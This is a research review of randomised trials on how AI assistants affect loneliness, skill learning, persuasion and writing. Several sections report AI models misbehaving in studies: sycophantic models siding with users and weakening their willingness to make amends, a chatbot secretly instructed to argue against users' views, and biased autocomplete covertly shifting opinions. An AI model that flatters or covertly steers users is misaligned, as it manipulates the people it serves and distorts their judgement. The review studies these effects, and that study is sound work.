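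*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

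Some lonelier groups may benefit for longer. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students. Those who used the companion app Replika followed a detailed plan that included academic help and psychological assessments, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from companionship. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weaker evidence than a randomised study, because people who join when they are especially lonely may improve anyway.

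### Adding and removing AI

Two large trials in 2026 varied whether people used AI, not just which kind they used. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov puts the number of participants at 12,365.

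People generally found the conversations pleasant, but the group assigned to have them became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. This is the strongest evidence of harm so far because the people asked to have the conversations were chosen at random.

The trial does not show that AI itself was the cause, however. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for the trial, suggested that daily conversations about personal matters might encourage people to brood on their problems. Writing in a diary every evening might do the same, and the control group had no such task. The trial was also large enough to detect effects of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small.

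In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away. In a trial from May to July 2026, they assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

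Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Participants in the two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. They did not spend significantly less time working, and their general mood did not change. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely than the control group.

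Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The two-week group could earn $80 for giving up AI, compared with $5.71 for the control group, though a bonus that raised people's spirits would probably have improved their mood too. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The study also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users.

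Across a population, even an effect of 0.10 standard deviations could matter. Suppose that 10% of people are severely lonely and that AI use raises everybody's loneliness score by that amount. If the scores are normally distributed, about 11.9% of people would then be above the same threshold for severe loneliness. Among 100 million users, that would be about another 1.9 million severely lonely people. A benefit of the same size would help a similar number. The trials cannot yet show that an effect measured over two weeks lasts for years.

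### Reconciling the trials

| Trial | What chance decided | People | Length | Loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | 981 | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | 2,028 | 4 weeks | No discernible effect of warmth |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | No overall effect |
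| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, another student or journal | 296 | 2 weeks | Less lonely only with another student |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or usual behaviour | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Lonelier with AI conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 | 2 weeks | Less lonely without AI |

These results conflict less than they seem. The trials by Fang's and Kirk's teams compared different kinds of chatbot, so an effect common to all chatbots would not have shown up as a difference between their groups. The French and American trials compared more AI use with less, and both found more loneliness with more use.

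The smaller trials could also have missed an effect. For a score such as loneliness, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

d = √(15.7 / n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With about 91 people per group, as in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, d is about 0.42. With about 327 people using each way of communicating, as in Fang's trial, it is about 0.22. Adjusting for starting scores might halve these figures, but an effect of 0.06, like the one Kirk's team found for personal conversations, could still go unnoticed.

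Findings differ on whether the amount of use matters. Fang's team found worse outcomes among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, daily time made no difference to how much people benefited from stopping, but those who had started using ChatGPT earlier benefited more. That may be a sign of a slow effect, or early adopters may differ from other users. The evidence for benefit also depends on when it is measured, since people could feel relief right after a conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month.

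On balance, the evidence suggests that chatbots can briefly comfort people and that using them often may slightly reduce people's contact with others. The evidence that they cause lasting dependence is much weaker. None of the trials lasted more than four weeks. The trials by Kirk, Fréget and Fang studied adults, though researchers have proposed a study of depression in adolescents.

### Possible early markers

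Several measures could serve as surrogate markers of dependence, but unlike LDL cholesterol in the trans fat trials, none yet has an established link to later harm.

Time spent with a chatbot is the easiest measure to record, and companies already have the data, but it can't be used to tell a dependent user from a busy programmer. Company estimates of how many users are emotionally reliant are also based on the content of conversations, but they would still need to be checked against what later happens to those users.

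Sadness at parting is closer to dependence. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test to their questionnaire, giving participants the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. About 44% did so, and they reported much more sadness at parting than the others. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But people may say goodbye out of politeness. Sadness at parting also predicted a desire for more AI companionship, which is not in itself a harm. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) examines people's motives for using AI socially as a possible warning sign, but the outcome is again problematic use rather than a later illness.

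Contact with other people is probably the most promising marker. It changed in the expected direction in both the French and the American trials, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human interaction. But it can mislead, since someone may see fewer people after leaving a bad relationship. Researchers would need to follow users for years to learn whether those whose contact falls because of AI later become depressed more often. Contact is easy to measure. Fréget and colleagues asked how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past week, and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household.

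## Loss of skill and persistence

Skill is easier to measure than emotional dependence, because researchers can take the assistant away and give people a test. But a low score can have different causes. Some people do worse for a few minutes after losing help they were relying on. Others never learned the skill, because the assistant did the work they would have learned from. Experienced people may also have lost the skill through lack of practice.

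These effects differ in how long they last and what would remedy them. A brief dip may be gone by the next morning, but an accountant who never learned to spot a false entry may lack that ability for a whole career. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the decay of an existing skill. It calls decay the most visible failure because people do worse on tests they used to pass. It also calls decay the simplest to remedy in principle, by restoring the lost practice. A failure to learn a skill is harder to detect because the student has no earlier score for comparison.

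Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the difference between output and ability into symbols. Y is the work someone produces with the assistant. K₀ is what that person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of use. The change in ability is therefore

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Y can rise while ΔK is zero or negative. Even a positive ΔK does not rule out harm. If students who use an assistant improve from 50 to 55 on a test, while similar students without it improve from 50 to 60, the users have learned only half of what they could have.

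### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that performance and persistence drop just after AI help ends. It reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension questions. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the model already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?" The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone, any of which they could skip.

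| Task | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 305-person experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated its result. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. The 585-person experiment instead used a pretest without the assistant, and the gap in scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A 6-point gap is roughly one fewer correct answer for every six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically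 significant, although it was in the reading experiment, so the evidence for lower scores is stronger than the evidence for giving up.

In the 585-person experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. People who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, well above the control group. The assistant is unlikely to have improved the scores of people who didn't use it, so more able or more determined people probably chose to work alone. The same self-selection may explain some of the low scores among those who asked for answers.

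It is also unclear how well the skipping reflects persistence in everyday life. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, and some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing their help. The control group had also practised fractions unaided for several minutes longer, which may explain part of the gap in scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. That is plausible, but they did not retest people an hour or a day later to see whether the effect lasted.

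The dip does not appear in every experiment. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people diagnosed the root cause of a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Previous AI use did no detectable harm, and less educated participants did modestly better after using it. However, the questions were about the task they had just finished, not new problems like the ones Liu's participants had to solve, so those who had used AI may have remembered what the assistant had told them.

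### Learning with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment on what students learned from practising with AI. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers assigned each class one of three ways to practise. Some classes had only books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

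| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had only books (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 30%). GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, though its interval runs from about 9% worse to 7% better. It more than doubled practice scores but produced no measurable gain in the exam. The paper's later title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describes these results more accurately than the earlier one.

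Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the harm and reported a benefit that did not exist.

GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students mistakes. But the exam loss was not significantly larger on problems where GPT Base made more logical errors. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that copying was the main cause. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they are less likely to teach students errors, but this accuracy also makes copying more rewarding. Some companies now offer study modes that guide students instead of answering directly. Fan found no public evaluation, up to mid-2026, of what students learn from them.

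Adults learning at work may face the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant and ran the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers and had 35 minutes. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

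Both trials reported a loss of 17%, but they calculated it differently. In the Turkish school, the loss was 17% of the control group's score, or about five marks out of 100, while among the engineers it was 17 marks out of 100. These losses equal about 0.2 and 0.74 standard deviations. Because the second trial had only 52 engineers, its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the two effects may not differ.

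How the engineers used AI seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more in the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%. But only two people used AI in the way that scored highest, at 86%. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also reports that people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better alone afterwards. It acknowledges that its design cannot show why. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers chose which version each class used.

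Other studies have found anything from a loss to a large gain in skill. Fan describes a trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes. Those given an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a supervised test without it, and kept most of that advantage a week later. In a trial by Barcaui, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. In a third trial, of 968 adults, people who practised expressing empathy themselves, with an AI assessing and coaching them, improved by almost a full standard deviation. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a university course on mathematical proofs, students with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but did no better or worse in an exam without it.

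*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. Students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. In Fan's summary, their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, as one would expect if they were copying answers and learning less. But nobody assigned students to use AI, so the conclusion assumes that nothing else changed for those problems.

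A widely publicised brain study adds little to this evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, but low activity during a task is not evidence of lost ability. Only 18 people returned for the session in which they swapped conditions, too few to establish a lasting effect.

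### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

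The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused.

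The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both age and sex and still found a fall. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination, and they had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months.

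The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Doctors may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the margin of error was about half the average, and the study cannot rule out a substantial change in either direction.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find any loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not significant after adjusting for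 differences between patients.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so lost skill may return once people work unaided again. The Norwegian trial did not count very small polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so perhaps they never relied on it. The result for these experienced doctors is also imprecise enough that their detection rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%.

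Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that experienced doctors lose skill when they use AI, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that unrestricted help can hinder learning.

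### From minutes to years

Even if ten minutes of AI use can lower someone's score, it doesn't follow that ten years would do far more damage. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a mathematical model of forgetting to several studies and estimates a loss of 2% a week for the Polish doctors. At that rate, their unaided detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the three-year study by Okumura's team.

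The 17% loss in the Turkish school was an average across four exams, each on a topic the students had just practised, but the model treats it as a decline that built up over four sessions. The model matches each study's losses by using a different rate of forgetting for each one, so the close fit is not evidence that the losses will continue.

A 15-minute experiment cannot show whether the effect it measures will fade, level off or grow. Someone surprised by the loss of an assistant may recover after a few problems. A student who fails an exam may start asking the assistant for explanations instead of answers. But a child who never masters fractions may struggle with algebra, and then with everything that depends on it, so a small early loss could lead to a much larger one.

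Testing the same people unaided several times would help to tell them apart. Suppose that researchers test AI users and similar non-users before a period of use, just after it ends, and again a month later:

| Effect | Users' unaided scores | Non-users' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brief dip | 60, 54, 60 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Failure to learn | 40, 44, 44 | 40, 50, 50 |
| Decay | 60, 54, 54 | 60, 60, 60 |

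In every row, users score six points below non-users just after they stop using the assistant, so a single test then could not distinguish these effects. The pretest distinguishes failure to learn from decay, and the later test distinguishes decay from a brief dip. Comparing people with their own earlier scores also removes stable differences between them, as it did in the Dutch trans fat trial. Non-users are still needed for comparison because people improve with experience and with practice from taking the tests.

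Repeated tests can also reveal a trend that would not show in one session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI immediately improved people's accuracy at checking claims. But over several weeks, their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using AI declined.

Such tests are uncommon, and the computer scientists who build assistants have shown little interest in the problem. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. Most of the evidence comes from education and medicine.

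### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have given up skills to machines before. Calculators replaced much mental arithmetic and satellite navigation replaced much map-reading, and most people seem content with this. One view is that losing a skill matters only if the tool fails or people need the skill to check its work.

The evidence on these older tools is thin. *The enrichment paradox* reports that mathematics scores in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, fell by 5.6% over two decades, and suggests that calculators did little damage. But scores can change over twenty years for many reasons. The paper also cites a study in which people who used satellite navigation more had a greater decline in spatial memory over three years (a strong correlation of −0.68), but the follow-up included only 13 people. Even if the link is real, a worse memory for routes may do drivers little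 practical harm.

The argument is convincing for a narrow skill that an adult no longer needs, but less so for children, who may need one skill to learn the next. Fan adds that earlier machines took over simpler mental work, so schools could move on to harder work that machines could not do. Students now hand over much of the harder work too. In an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, about 40% involved creating something and 30% involved analysis. These figures don't measure whether students learn less by delegating this work.

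Checking an assistant's work is a more immediate problem, because people need some of the skill themselves to recognise a mistake. The engineers who used AI did worst at finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need for checking. In the Turkish school, GPT Base's errors sharply lowered students' practice scores, so many students evidently did not catch them. More accurate models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

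Unlike pocket calculators, assistants can also fail for millions of users at once, because of a fault at the provider or a change to the model. If people lose the skills to work without an assistant, a company or regulator that discovers some other harm will find the assistant harder to withdraw.

The colonoscopy figures allow a rough comparison of costs and benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors who are used to AI detect 6.0 points less without it, a clinic that uses it for a share s of examinations changes its overall detection rate by

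8.1s − 6.0(1 − s)

percentage points. The result is positive when s is above about 43%. The Polish centres used AI in 734 of 1,382 examinations after introducing it, or 53%, which would give a net gain of about 1.5 points. That may be too optimistic. If doctors do worse without AI because they have grown used to it, then trials in which the same doctors alternate between the two will exaggerate its benefit.

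People could preserve a skill without giving up the tool by regularly practising without it. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Pilots can practise in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody, but if a hospital had its doctors practise by switching off the AI for some colonoscopies, those patients would face a higher risk of a missed growth.

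## Shifts in belief and expression

Measuring how far people's views have moved does not show whether anyone was harmed. Unlike a lower score on an unaided test, which is a loss, a change of mind may be an improvement.

Assistants could move a population's beliefs in four main ways. A model may argue for a position, or slant the suggestions it makes as someone writes. It may flatter users until they hold their existing views more firmly. And because millions of people consult the same few models, their views may converge even if nobody tries to influence them.

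### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

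The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The researchers had recruited these people to discuss politics, which few users choose to do with an assistant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis which found that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The paper's own experiment tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. American voters used a custom chatbot for four weeks, and Velez and colleagues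 then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight. One version had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some people who had used the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

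Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that these effects would shift a hypothetical vote on basic income by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. A one-point shift among 100 million users would be a million people, but the interval for the one-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it is consistent with no shift.

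The hidden instruction had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to follow it. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the slanted version never saw a mention. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it was growing. Users of the slanted version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

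A determined company might produce a larger effect, since the instruction was deliberately mild and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. Outsiders would struggle to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for loneliness trials, detecting it reliably takes about 13,600 people in each group, or fewer if researchers know what participants thought beforehand.

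### Slanted writing help

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The writers then completed a survey of their attitudes, and independent judges rated the posts. Both the posts and the attitudes shifted towards the assistant's side.

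Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led a follow-up with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. Participants were unaware that their opinions had changed. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the bias to them before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

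Interviews and observations in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest one way these shifts could happen. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from those a biased assistant had offered and may never have thought of ideas it left out. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

Half a point is about ten times the shift that eight weeks of hidden persuasion produced. The writers' views may have shifted more because they had to think about the slanted topic. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or secretly favourable to it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden slant can therefore shift attitudes when people spend time on the subject, as they do when drafting an essay or a speech.

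### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how often 11 models sided with users. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame. In all of these posts, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

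The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who had the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the model's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

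These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised, and nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. People have also preferred flattery when they could compare chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which to continue with. The flattering one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

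A company that trains models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make the models more flattering, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. Satisfaction scores would be as misleading here as in the Turkish mathematics classes.

Flattery can affect political views too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports this effect in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. An opinion poll could easily miss it, because flattery pushes people in different directions. If it makes supporters of a policy five points more favourable and opponents five points less so, the average in an evenly divided population does not change. Researchers would also have to measure how spread out opinions are.

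### Convergence

The clearest demonstration of convergence comes from essays that predate ChatGPT. In 2021, 86 university students wrote about self-driving cars and revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students made small revisions that changed the meaning of their essays in different directions, while the models made much larger revisions that moved the essays in a common direction, regardless of which company made the model.

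This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

AI can help people write without reducing the variety of their ideas. In a study of metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the range of ideas across a group shrank when AI supplied them, but was preserved when people thought of the metaphors and AI only polished the wording. A whole argument may be harder to polish without changing its ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved people's individual stories but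 made the stories more alike.

Some claims of convergence are exaggerated because of what researchers compare. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticises a well-known paper that compared different models' answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Answers to the same question will be more alike simply because they share a topic. With a stricter comparison, some of the similarity remained but much of it disappeared, and changing the models' instructions made their answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the underlying problem is real.

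### Traces in writing and speech

Outside experiments, the best evidence of AI's influence on expression comes from counting words. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, applies this idea to vocabulary.

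Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to nearly 1.2 million papers. They used 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT's release, including "delves", "potential" and "these". For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line into later years. On that trend, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" by December 2025, but 50% did.

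That gap can be turned into a minimum for AI use. Let h be the share of human-written abstracts that contain the word, a the share of AI-assisted abstracts that do, and u the share of all abstracts written with AI help. The share that researchers observe, q, is then

q = (1 − u)h + ua

which gives

u = (q − h) / (a − h)

Nobody can observe a, but it is at most 1, so u must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h). For the word "these", this minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Counting papers that contain any of a set of marker words raises the minimum, because nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025.

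A paper counts as AI-assisted even if its authors used AI to edit only one paragraph, and many had good reason to use it. In 2025, the estimated share of AI-assisted papers was 72% for countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for countries where most are. The method also becomes less reliable over time because it assumes that human writing would have continued to follow earlier trends. People may pick up words that chatbots use often, or avoid them so as not to sound like a chatbot.

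Unscripted speech shows whether people have picked up the words that chatbots favour, since a speaker cannot paste in a chatbot's text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. It compared each word that ChatGPT favoured with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than predicted. Its use later fell to 15% below the prediction, as newer models arrived and the public learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than predicted.

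In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described new pictures a few minutes later, without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

None of this is evidence of changed beliefs. Someone who starts saying "mug" hasn't changed their opinion of the object, and a biologist who lets a chatbot tidy an abstract still believes the results. Even a change in what an essay argues may not reflect a change in what its writer believes. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm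 opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The essays also include text written by the model, which its users may not believe. To study changes in belief, researchers have to ask people what they believe, preferably before and after they use the assistant. Vocabulary counts can't replace those questions, but they show how quickly a few models can affect how an entire profession writes.

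### The lock-in argument

Small shifts in belief could build up if models learn from people who have learned from models. Suppose a user mildly suspects a food is unhealthy and says so to an assistant. The developer trains the next version partly on such conversations, and that version repeats the suspicion. The user takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, even though nobody has learned anything new about the food. The version after that then learns from the user's greater confidence.

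Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, put this argument into mathematics. One AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same quantity, and each user keeps receiving fresh evidence about it. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

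(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and otherwise finds the true one. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for a false answer to take hold.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are unlikely to stay the same as the group grows, so this result is less alarming for a product with a billion users than it looks. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there were. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives a rough indication, from a laboratory study, of how much people do trust an AI. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds about 33% of the time, so the AI had considerable influence, but they usually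 kept to their own judgement. People may defer more on subjects they know less about.

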